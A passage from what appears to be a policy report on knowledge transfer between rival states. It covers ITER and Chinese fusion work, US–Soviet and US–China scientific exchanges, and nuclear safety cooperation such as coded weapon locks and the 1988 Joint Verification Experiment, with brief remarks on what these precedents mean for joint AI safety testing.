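Published papers do too. In 2024 Commonwealth Fusion Systems described its powerful new magnets in academic journals, and the following summer the Shanghai company Energy Singularity published a paper on a very similar one. ITER's main magnets use an older kind of superconductor, so Energy Singularity can't simply have copied those. Dennis Whyte, a co-founder of the American company, said that building such a magnet so quickly took much more than reverse engineering. Anyone could read the papers, but few countries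 had the suppliers and engineers to use them within a year.

Comparing India with China gives a rough idea of how much ITER membership does by itself. India pays the same share of the costs as China, and by the end of 2024 it had earned almost as much credit for work in kind, 184,840 units. Yet India has no tokamak like BEST under construction. The two countries make different parts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that ITER work helps a country much more if it is already investing heavily at home. ITER probably gave China some manufacturing skills, especially in making strand, years earlier than it would otherwise have had them. It is much harder to credit ITER with the Chinese programme as a whole, on which the government has spent or committed many times the cost of its ITER parts.

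Even if China has learned more, the United States has not necessarily suffered a net loss. Fusion research with lasers can help weapons designers, but ITER doesn't use lasers to create fusion, and its members may use what they get from it only for peaceful purposes. The American worry is mostly commercial. In the Deccan Herald article, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California warned that the United States might find a workable design first but that China might build it on an industrial scale sooner. Nobody sells fusion electricity yet, so this loss hasn't happened and may never happen.

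The United States has started to give up chances to learn from China. No Americans attended the main international fusion conference when Chengdu hosted it in October 2025, and three researchers said the Energy Department had discouraged them from going. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, attended and said China was now innovating, not simply copying.

### What it costs to divide the work

The partners in the International Space Station mostly built whole modules, but ITER's members often share the production of a single component. Europe, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and China all made conductor for the same set of magnets. Each needed a supplier of strand, a way of making cable and a successful test before production could start. China did all this to make 7.5 percent of the conductor, ten lengths totalling less than six kilometres. One or two factories could have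 made all of the conductor with fewer tests and less equipment, but fewer countries would have learned how to make it.

Shared production also makes it harder to fit parts together. ITER's vacuum vessel will consist of nine steel sectors, each more than 14 metres high, which workers have to weld into a ring. Europe and South Korea make the sectors in different factories. In November 2022 the ITER Organization announced that the edges of the sectors already delivered deviated from the design, which would make them hard to weld. It had also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the cold magnets from heat. Both problems required long repairs.

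Not all of these defects are evidence against dividing the work. Cracked pipes would have leaked no matter who made the rest of the machine, and the sector defects did not come from a misunderstanding between the two producers, since all the sectors delivered by then came from South Korea. But when one organisation designs a part, a second makes it and a third has to install it, a deviation can go unnoticed or unresolved for longer.

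Having two producers also helped. The members originally assigned seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. In 2016 they moved two of Europe's sectors to South Korea, which could take them on because it already knew how to make them. South Korea delivered its fourth and last sector in 2024, while Europe finished its fifth only in the autumn of 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026).

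ITER is far behind its original schedule. Its builders first aimed to produce a plasma in 2018 and later moved the date to 2025. Under the current 2024 plan, research will start in 2034 and the magnets will reach full energy in 2036. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for full fusion power, has slipped from 2035 to 2039. Costs have risen too. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*.

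ITER's managers can point to causes of the delay other than the division of work. Presenting the new plan, Bécoulet listed late deliveries, quality problems, issues with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and unrealistic plans. At least the last three could have delayed a project with a single builder. The managers also chose to do more work before starting the machine. They replaced the vessel's intended beryllium lining with tungsten and gave up the plasma planned for 2025, which would have meant running a machine with known defects, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

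Large fusion machines can take a long time to build even when a single country builds them. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory needed 20 years to build the National Ignition Facility and get it fully running, according to the laboratory's director.

Recent progress supports the managers' reply up to a point. The seventh of the nine vessel modules went into place on 25 and 26 November 2026. A 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (roughly, "New progress in building the world's largest 'artificial sun'"), reports that assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 plan and that the last two modules should follow in the second quarter of 2027. The division of work among the members hasn't changed, so it evidently doesn't make delay inevitable.

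But staying ahead of this schedule is a modest test, because it allows about eight more years before research starts. All the large parts for the core of the machine have now arrived, and one organisation is assembling them at one site. Dividing the work would have done most of its damage earlier, while factories on several continents were developing and making those parts. One would also expect that arrangement to lead to late deliveries and quality problems, which are two of the causes on Bécoulet's list.

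Nobody knows how many years of ITER's delay came from dividing the work, because no country has built a machine like it on its own. China may be the first to try, with CFEDR. If China finishes sooner and at lower cost, that will be partly because its engineers could learn from ITER's mistakes.

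## Exchanges of scientists between rival states

ITER's members mostly exchange finished parts and the documents that go with them. In a scientific exchange, a rival's researchers may instead spend a year inside a laboratory, where they can pick up tacit knowledge that licences and drawings don't convey. The United States began such exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1958, under strict quotas, and with China around 1979, with almost no limit on numbers.

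### Who went and who chose

On 27 January 1958 William Lacy of the State Department and the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, signed an agreement on exchanges in culture, technology and education. The two governments negotiated a new version of this Lacy-Zarubin agreement about every two years. Their academies of sciences added a programme for established researchers in 1959.

Byrnes (1976), in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, counts slightly more than 1,000 American scholars who spent at least two months in the Soviet Union in those years. About 650 were graduate students and young scholars who stayed for an academic year. A similar number of Soviets came to the United States. The programmes were small for such large countries, and in most years more students from Iceland than from the Soviet Union studied in America.

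The quotas kept the numbers equal, but the two sides sent different kinds of people. About 80 percent of the Americans specialized in Russian history, literature, politics or related subjects. In 1969–70 all 29 Soviets in the main programme were scientists, and two years later 31 of 34 were scientists or engineers. Many of the Soviet visitors were experts who did classified work at home, according to a CIA paper in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

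This mismatch arose because Soviet leaders wanted technology, while American officials wanted their artists, exhibitions and ideas to reach Soviet citizens. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) recounts that Washington often withheld approval for technical visits until Moscow accepted cultural ones. Byrnes, who took part in the exchanges, compares the system to horse-trading, in which one side gave access to a laboratory and the other to a library.

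American scholars generally went to pursue their own research, and the Soviet authorities could reject them or their topics. Soviet intelligence agencies screened Soviet candidates, and after returning home, Soviet visitors had to report on what they had seen. In Hamel's terms, the Soviets had more intent to learn and the Americans were more transparent. The American public seems to have noticed the risk, since in a 1963 poll 69 percent approved of exchanging young scholars but only 34 percent favoured exchanging scientists and engineers.

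### Whether the balance was fair

In 1977 a panel led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton University reviewed the academies' exchange programme for the US National Academy of Sciences, drawing on surveys of more than 100 American participants. At the programme's peak in the mid-1970s, each side sent researchers abroad for a total of 167 person-months a year.

According to the National Research Council, the panel concluded that the Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them, but it expected the exchange to become more equal. It considered the programme worthwhile because the United States had gained substantial scientific benefits and a better view of new Soviet work. The panel was not very worried about the transfer of sensitive technology, because the programme concentrated on basic research.

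The surveys covered only the American side. An American physicist could say what he had explained to a visitor, but he could hardly know how much the visitor had understood or later used. The Kaysen panel's finding is therefore better evidence of what the Americans taught than of what their visitors learned. But the participants had an interest in keeping the programme going, so their admission that they had taught more than they learned is fairly credible.

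Byrnes wrote that American scientists agreed that the Soviets learned "far more" than the Americans from the research agreements of the 1970s. He gave no measurements, but he listed subjects the Soviets had learned about through exchanges in general, including polio vaccines, business management, electronics and oil drilling. One reason for the imbalance is that few Americans went to the Soviet Union to do research. Three years after the two governments signed a much-publicised science agreement in 1972, only one American scientist had begun research there under it.

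### How much leaked through open science

By 1982 American officials were more worried about weapons than about fairness. The CIA paper argued that Soviet exchange candidates had nearly always proposed research in fields that had direct military applications and where the Soviet Union was behind. In each of the previous two years, more than a third of the 50 proposals in the main programme for graduate students and young faculty had been completely unacceptable. One Soviet scientist had joined American work on fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel, and the CIA thought he had almost certainly gone home to work on related weapons.

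A panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University examined such claims for the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Intelligence agencies gave the whole panel secret briefings, and six members with high clearances saw more. Officials said that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union had acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Scientists and students accounted for only "a small percentage".

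The panel found no documented case of open scientific communication causing a serious loss. Some Soviet visitors had strayed from their agreed subjects or evaded travel limits, and one or two had clearly broken the law. But the panel could not link any of these episodes to an improvement in a Soviet weapon.

The six members with high clearances also reported how the government screened visitors. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reports that the responsible committee formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the programmes it screened and judged that about a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of the total, posed significant problems. The CIA's figure of more than a third is much higher, but it covers one small programme whose participants stayed a long time. The danger may well have been concentrated in that programme.

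The 70 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. Officials sorted acquisitions by the organisation that collected them, and intelligence services used open methods as well as spying. Some exchange visitors had intelligence assignments, so it isn't clear which heading their discoveries would fall under. The agencies had only recently begun to study leaks systematically. To prove that an exchange had helped the Soviet military, an analyst would have had to trace a piece of knowledge from an American laboratory to a particular weapon.

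Even a successful visitor might have found it hard to use what he had learned. The National Academies describe Soviet weapons designers as conservative and cut off from other researchers by secrecy, so a scientist who had learned something useful in California might never have met the engineers who needed it. But the Soviet government gave its military very high priority and may have overcome these obstacles. The Corson panel called the evidence fragmentary and conflicting.

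### Strict control over a few areas

The Corson panel worried most about tacit knowledge, which it called know-how, such as the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a working microchip. A visitor could learn these steps only by spending a long time on a project. The panel therefore proposed strict control over contact with Soviet scientists in a few narrow areas and openness in all others.

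The National Academies recommended no limits on access to university research unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
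- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

Basic mathematics would usually fail the first three tests. A new way to make dense microchips might pass all four. But it would fail the fourth if a Swiss laboratory offered the same method to anyone, because an American restriction would not keep it from the Soviets.

The government could classify research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For other work that met all four criteria, the panel accepted two milder restrictions. A contract could bar citizens of certain countries from taking part in the project, although they could still attend ordinary classes and use the campus. The contract could also give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would decide whether to publish.

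The panel wanted to keep the list short because secrecy also slows American researchers by keeping them from learning from each other's results and finding each other's mistakes. It thought "security by accomplishment" had more to offer than security by secrecy. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan adopted much of this approach in a directive that left fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the main way to control the exceptions.

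Governments could apply the fourth test, which concerns the baseline, to joint AI safety work. If China can already get a testing method from British researchers, withholding it achieves little. The third test is harder to apply because it requires predicting what a rival's engineers could do with the method.

### What Americans learned in return

The Soviet Union had much to teach in fields that depended more on thought than on equipment. Byrnes thought specialists on Russia had benefited greatly from the exchanges, but that Americans in other fields had gained too, especially in mathematics and basic physics. American doctors learned from Soviet research on high blood pressure, immunology and blood diseases. In Time's *Scouting the Russians*, American scientists who had visited Soviet institutes thought the United States still led in theoretical physics but might not for long. The magazine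 called mathematics a traditional Russian speciality.

As with Apollo-Soyuz, the Americans started out knowing less about the other side's work. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to sift and distribute foreign publications. When Washington refused visas to Soviet guests, some American hosts objected that their own work was already in print, while their guests' work was largely unknown.

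Deutch and colleagues found that information flowed considerably more evenly in exchanges of experienced professionals than in exchanges of less skilled people. An expert probably has more to offer in return than a student, although Soviet experts may have had some advantage because officials briefed them before they left. Both sides gathered intelligence, and participants from the United States brought back significant information about Soviet military technology.

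The largest American gain may have been knowledge of Soviet society. In 1955 only about a dozen American scholars had ever lived and studied in the Soviet Union. By 1975 hundreds had, and they taught students and advised officials. They generally came home more critical of the Soviet system. But these scholars were not the engineers who had taught the Soviet visitors, and a better history of the Russian Revolution would not make up for a lost weapons secret. The two countries' gains cannot be measured in the same unit, so whether the exchange was fair depends on how much a government values each.

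The exchange also changed some of the Soviets who took part. Two of the first Soviet students at Columbia University were Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer, and Alexander Yakovlev, who later helped Mikhail Gorbachev design his policy of openness. Kalugin later called the exchanges a Trojan horse that had helped erode the Soviet system. Soviet leaders had feared such an effect from the start, but neither government could have estimated it when it filled its quota for 1958.

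### The United States and China since 1979

The first group of about 50 Chinese scholars arrived in the United States in December 1978, just before the two countries established diplomatic relations. On 31 January 1979 Deng Xiaoping and President Jimmy Carter signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. American policy at the time was to help China modernise. The National Academies noted in 1982 that the government was restricting Chinese students at American universities, which did not fit that policy.

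No quota kept the exchange between the United States and China equal. The Institute of International Education counted about 372,500 Chinese students in the United States in 2019–20, the highest number so far, and about 266,000 in 2024–25. Fewer than 12,000 Americans studied in China in 2018–19, many of them on short courses, and by 2024 only about 1,000 did. Scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories also met in the 1990s, but students were by far the largest part of the exchange.

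Less knowledge moved to China than these numbers alone would suggest, because the Chinese students with the most advanced training mostly stayed in the United States. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in 2017. China's education ministry, by contrast, reports that 86 percent of Chinese students who had finished their studies abroad by 2019 returned home. The ministry's figure covers all countries and all degrees, including many one-year master's courses, so both figures can be correct.

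The United States therefore received much of the benefit of training Chinese scientists, because they went on to work in American laboratories. Even so, a few returning scientists can bring back a lot of know-how. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Shi, Liu and Wang studied a Chinese programme that recruited young scientists from abroad. They reported that those who returned went on to publish more than comparable scientists who had stayed overseas, mainly because they had more funding and larger research teams. Like the engineers who came home from ITER, these scientists had somewhere to use what they had learned.

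The science agreement also produced benefits for both countries. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health agencies gave folic acid to women in China and followed almost 250,000 pregnancies. In the northern region, where serious brain and spine defects had been common, the pills prevented most of them. Neither country lost anything when the other used this result. Critics of the agreement pointed instead to a joint project with weather balloons. In 2023, a few months after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, members of a House committee warned that such work could help the Chinese military and asked the State Department to let the agreement expire.

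After two short extensions and a lapse, the governments renewed the agreement on 13 December 2024 for five years, starting from that August. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies. It adds rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data, and the State Department said the agreement would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The US government's list of those technologies includes AI. Officials could argue that testing an AI model for dangers is different from developing one, but a joint testing project would be safer with its own agreement.

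### Whose research suffered when ties weakened

American policy changed abruptly enough in 2018 that researchers could compare science before and after. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began to investigate scientists who might have concealed foreign ties. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that lasted until February 2022. The campaign made many scientists wary of working with Chinese colleagues, including scientists who had broken no rules.

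Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, tracked the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China to those who had collaborated with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, especially when the researchers accounted for each paper's impact. The fall was sharper in fields with more American-Chinese collaboration.

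*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design to study the Chinese side. It compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. The average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell after the China Initiative began. The fall was largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. This suggests that the Chinese researchers had been getting something from their American partners that they couldn't easily replace, and that the ablest had been getting the most, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters.

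Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied the United States and China in *Building a Wall Around Science*. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Scientists in China began to cite American research much less, while Americans cited Chinese research as often as before. Researchers in China did not publish fewer papers on average as a result. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6 percent less productive.

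The last two studies disagree less than they seem to. One measured the quality of work by Chinese researchers with American partners, and the other measured how much researchers across China published. A loss for the first group could easily disappear in a national average. The studies show damage on both sides, and in the United States it fell partly on people the country had trained and wanted to keep. Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The policy was meant to stop knowledge from reaching China, but it seems to have led some scientists to take their knowledge there.

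None of these comparisons is a true experiment. The pandemic interrupted travel and laboratory work from 2020, and China kept its borders closed longer than most countries. The studies compared scientists with different foreign partners partly to account for general disruptions, but this can't remove the effect of a disruption that was worse for China. The effects on productivity are also fairly small so far, and the careers of students who went elsewhere have just begun.

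### What publication counts can show

A count of papers before and after a break in ties can show that a partnership was useful and which group was hurt more by losing it, but not exactly what people learned. If a Chinese chemist publishes weaker papers without her American partner, she may have lost a teacher, or just the use of the partner's microscope. If she lost only the microscope, she had learned less from the partnership than her earlier papers suggested.

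Output can even fall when more knowledge becomes available. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics then became less productive, moved to lower-ranked institutions more often and were less likely to write outstanding papers. This was probably because they had to compete with the newcomers for a limited number of jobs and places in journals.

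Citations measure learning more directly. In *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), Ina Ganguli found that Americans cited Soviet-era papers more often after the Russian scientists who wrote them moved to the United States. The effect was strongest for important papers and for those that Americans could already read. Having the author nearby evidently helped even when Americans already had access to the paper. The drop in Chinese citations of American work is harder to interpret, because Chinese scientists may have stopped reading it, found good substitutes at home or become more reluctant to cite it.

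Like patents, both measures miss secret work. If the Soviet visitor who studied fuel-air explosives did go home to build weapons, a study based on publications would miss what he learned in America.

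## Nuclear safety and security cooperation between rivals

A government may want its rival to learn about nuclear safety, because a rival's weapon could go off by accident or a rogue officer could fire it. In scientific exchanges, by contrast, officials mostly worry that a rival's visitors will learn something useful for weapons. This difference makes nuclear safety the closest precedent for joint AI safety work.

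The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. In 1960 the physicist Harold Agnew toured NATO bases in Europe with members of Congress. They found that sometimes only one American sentry stood between allied pilots and American bombs. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962. That December, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton described the basic idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear it and consider doing the same.

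### Ding's argument

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why the United States had helped its main enemy in this way but later refused to give locks to China and Pakistan, with which it had better relations. His explanation is based on how complex the technology is.

A country can share a simple safety device with a rival by describing it. Once Soviet engineers knew that a weapon could have a coded lock, they could design one to fit their own bombs without either side needing to see the other's.

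Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the warhead, where an intruder couldn't bypass them, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. To fit such a lock, an engineer has to know how the warhead's electrical system works and what happens to it in a fire or a crash. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so engineers from both sides would have to work together for a long time.

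Through that contact, the country receiving help could learn how American warheads work, and the Americans could learn how to disable the other country's weapons. Ding therefore expects governments to share complex safety technology only if their scientists already have strong ties. Scientists who know each other well can work out which problems are safe to discuss, and they have some reason to trust each other's answers.

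| Recipient | What the United States could offer | Earlier contact between weapons scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Basic idea of a coded lock | Almost none | Shared publicly |
| Russia, 1990s | Safer transport and storage of warheads, protection of nuclear material | Joint tests in 1988, then regular visits | Shared on a large scale |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks and safer warhead designs | Visits since the late 1970s, but little joint work | Withheld |
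| Pakistan, 2000s | Modern locks | Very little | Locks withheld, simpler help provided |

The help to Russia included armoured blankets, stronger containers for warheads and safer railway wagons to carry them. The New York Times reported in 2007 that, since the attacks of September 2001, the United States had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training for Pakistan. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to switch off their weapons.

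It is unclear how much the 1962 speech achieved. The Soviet Union did put locks on its weapons, but it had always kept its warheads under tight central control and might have developed locks anyway. The case shows that the United States could share the idea at little risk, but not that sharing it made Soviet weapons safer.

### Political cost and fear of proliferation

Another possible explanation is that leaders help a rival when doing so carries little political risk. Good relations do not explain the pattern, since the United States was more willing to help the Soviet Union in 1962 than China in 1994 or Pakistan in 2002, although it had better relations with the latter two. But political risk also depends on the form the help takes. A speech at an academic conference attracts little criticism, whereas a visit by Chinese engineers to a weapons laboratory can end an official's career. Simple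 technology is therefore both technically easier and less politically risky to share, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

The other alternative explanation, fear of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries), fits Pakistan well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear powers and forbids them to help any other country make nuclear weapons. American lawyers worried that giving Pakistan a lock for its weapons might count as such help.

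The same explanation is less convincing for China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear power because it exploded its first bomb in 1964, but American officials still used it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes the episode in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). When Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in 1982, his hosts asked for help with permissive action links. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials told him that the treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with these locks from Russia instead.

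Hecker writes that in the 1990s most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Anything the Americans taught China might therefore have reached those countries too.

Scientists' contacts were one difference between Russia and China. Another was that the United States had far more to gain from helping Russia, because the Soviet collapse had left thousands of warheads in a country that could barely pay its guards. Governments also decide how much contact scientists have. Chinese and American weapons scientists had known each other for more than a decade by 1994, but Washington would not let them work together on warhead safety. Ding's argument rests on only four cases, and it explains what kind of help two rivals can exchange better than it explains why a government permits it.

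### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together to settle a dispute about measurement. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The State Department put the uncertainty in these estimates at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons (Lamb, 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*).

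The Reagan administration preferred to measure the size of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so each pulse returns sooner than the last. The timing shows how fast the shock wave is moving through the rock, and a larger explosion produces a faster wave. The method works only if the inspectors can put their cable within metres of the explosion, which means spending weeks at the other side's test site.

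The Soviets preferred seismic measurements taken from a distance, which they considered reliable enough and much cheaper. The two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in Nevada and one near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) presented the experiment as a way to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept CORRTEX. According to Soviet press reports translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), Soviet officials hoped the experiment would lead to a ban on all tests. CORRTEX would be useless for verifying such a ban because it can't detect a secret explosion.

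In Nevada on 17 August, Soviet specialists took readings from cables in the hole that held the bomb and in a second hole beside it. They could also use seismic stations nearby and in the Soviet Union. At Semipalatinsk on 14 September, 46 American experts were on site for an explosion 642 metres underground. They took cable readings from both holes and used distant seismic stations, but chose not to take seismic readings nearby because their government was promoting CORRTEX, the cable method.

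The Nevada results were awkward for the American government. Press reports cited by Lamb put the expected size of the explosion at about 140 kilotons, and readings from the American seismic network were consistent with that. The two American CORRTEX cables gave slightly more than 150 and slightly more than 160 kilotons. If CORRTEX had been as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two readings that high would have been only about one in 300.

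### Measuring a bomb without revealing its design

The scientists had to measure each explosion without learning how the bomb worked. Analysing the radioactive debris would have been the most precise method, but it can reveal a weapon's design, so treaty negotiators usually rule it out. Even the CORRTEX cable could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which also contains design information, so American engineers built their recorders to avoid measuring it. Lamb adds that negotiators could require metal enclosures around the recorders to block stray signals, and special procedures for inspecting the canister that holds the bomb.

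The Soviets had first proposed that each side bring its own bomb to the other's test site. The visitors would know roughly how large the explosion should be and could use that to check both methods. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at home. Neither had to hand over a weapon, but they lost the independent check. They agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the same hole as the bomb as the true size of the explosion, although this was one of the methods they were supposed to test.

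These precautions protected the bomb designs but not all other information. In January 1988, 20 experts from each country visited the other's site to see how it conducted tests. In June, each side gave the other seismic recordings, geological information and estimated sizes for five of its earlier tests. The Americans also learned that the Soviets couldn't drill two holes that deep close enough together, so the United States flew in its own drilling rig and crew.

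The United States probably learned more from the geology. Once it knew how the rock at Semipalatinsk transmitted shock waves, it could improve its estimates of every Soviet test there, past and future. Studies cited by Lamb suggested that calibrating the site would reduce the uncertainty of seismic estimates from a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 to 1.3, about the uncertainty officials expected from CORRTEX. The Soviets had less to gain from the geology because many American seismic stations already published their data, but they gained experience with a method that American laboratories had spent years developing. No one has shown that either government lost a warhead design, and both ratified the treaty in 1990.

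The people involved thought the contact was the main result. *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada. He valued getting to know American nuclear physicists more than the measuring procedures. Four years later, many of the same laboratories began working together to secure nuclear material in Russia. This supports Ding's view that complex help depends on earlier contact, although Mikhailov and his colleagues were recalling a project they were proud of.

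### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

China's weapons scientists wanted a similar relationship. Their main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who first visited Los Alamos in 1978. He arranged Agnew's visit to the test site at Lop Nur, where Agnew picked up rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. The samples served the same purpose as the geological data from Semipalatinsk. In 1990 Yang brought five more Americans to Lop Nur. Only two were full-fledged weapons scientists from Los Alamos, and the Chinese knew this. The other three worked with American foreign intelligence.

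China showed the Americans more of its weapons sites than it saw in return. When a Chinese delegation asked to visit the Nevada test site in 1994, the Energy Department refused. That October Hecker and four colleagues toured the main Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang. They found primitive facilities, good scientists and a director with surprising freedom to arrange foreign contacts. The Americans had already concluded, from talks with Chinese scientists that year, that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off by accident.

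Hecker wanted to start with basic science and move on to warhead safety once the scientists trusted each other. The State Department limited the programme to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The programme's main event was a demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies into a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

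These subjects suited the United States better than the Chinese laboratory. Its former director, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The laboratory's main job was to maintain China's warheads, and it wanted to work with Americans on basic science partly because that would be cheaper than developing it alone. The American restrictions therefore kept the programme away from the subjects where the Chinese side stood to gain the most private benefit, but they also gave the Chinese side less reason to take part.

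### The Cox Committee's charges

The programme ended after a US House committee led by Christopher Cox investigated Chinese acquisition of American technology. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given American officials in Taiwan documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced warhead for submarine missiles, and some information about six other warheads. The committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use elements of that information in its next missiles. It listed contact with scientists from the American weapons laboratories as one of China's sources.

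The New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Lee spent months in solitary confinement but was never charged with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker considers that charge too mild for what he calls egregious security violations, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

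Scholars at Stanford University replied that the committee had some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. They objected that readers couldn't tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from published sources. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah took a middle position. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably developed weapons faster as a result. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. The panel also urged the government to assess contacts between the laboratories separately, because those contacts might improve safety.

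| Account | What China learned | What the United States learned |
|---|---|---|
| Cox Committee | Design information on advanced American warheads | Not a main concern of the report |
| Jeremiah panel | Basic design information, mainly useful as a guide | Contacts with laboratories potentially valuable, but not yet assessed |
| Hecker | How to protect nuclear material, and how American laboratories organise research | How China's weapons laboratories worked and where their safety was weak |

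Hecker argues that China was more interested in how Americans built a good laboratory than in any particular weapon. Chinese visitors, students and returning scientists learned how American researchers tie computer models to experiments and how laboratories train young staff. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines and added a graduate school, which had 1,266 students in 2021.

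Hecker ran Los Alamos during the years in question and championed the programme, so he has good reason to play down what China took. His account of the laboratories is more credible because he concedes that China gained knowledge of how to run a weapons laboratory, which the Cox Committee largely missed by focusing on stolen designs. That knowledge may be more useful than an old warhead drawing, and security classification doesn't protect it. But China could also learn it from American universities and published descriptions, so it would probably have gained most of it without the programme. The laboratory programme of the 1990s was also too short and narrow to have taught China much of it.

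### After the collapse

China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox report. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that China would resume cooperation if the United States stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials were willing to say it had been legal, but not that it had benefited both sides. General Qian Shaojun, who ran the Chinese weapons programme, insisted on both statements. The Chinese public had largely believed the Cox report, which made the country's weapons pioneers look like thieves even to some of their friends and relatives. The disagreement about who had benefited therefore did more lasting damage than anything known to have leaked through the programme.

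After the break, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russian weapons laboratories, as they had since the early 1990s. That work was still going on in 2020, and the science was much closer to weapons than anything in the American programme. China later built modern facilities for maintaining warheads without testing them. Hecker now considers China competitive in most of this technology, while the United States has lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme.

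Civilian cooperation between the United States and China recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding large amounts of radioactive material. Their largest joint project was a nuclear security centre on the outskirts of Beijing, which they agreed to build in 2011 and opened in March 2016. It trains guards and inspectors from China and the wider region.

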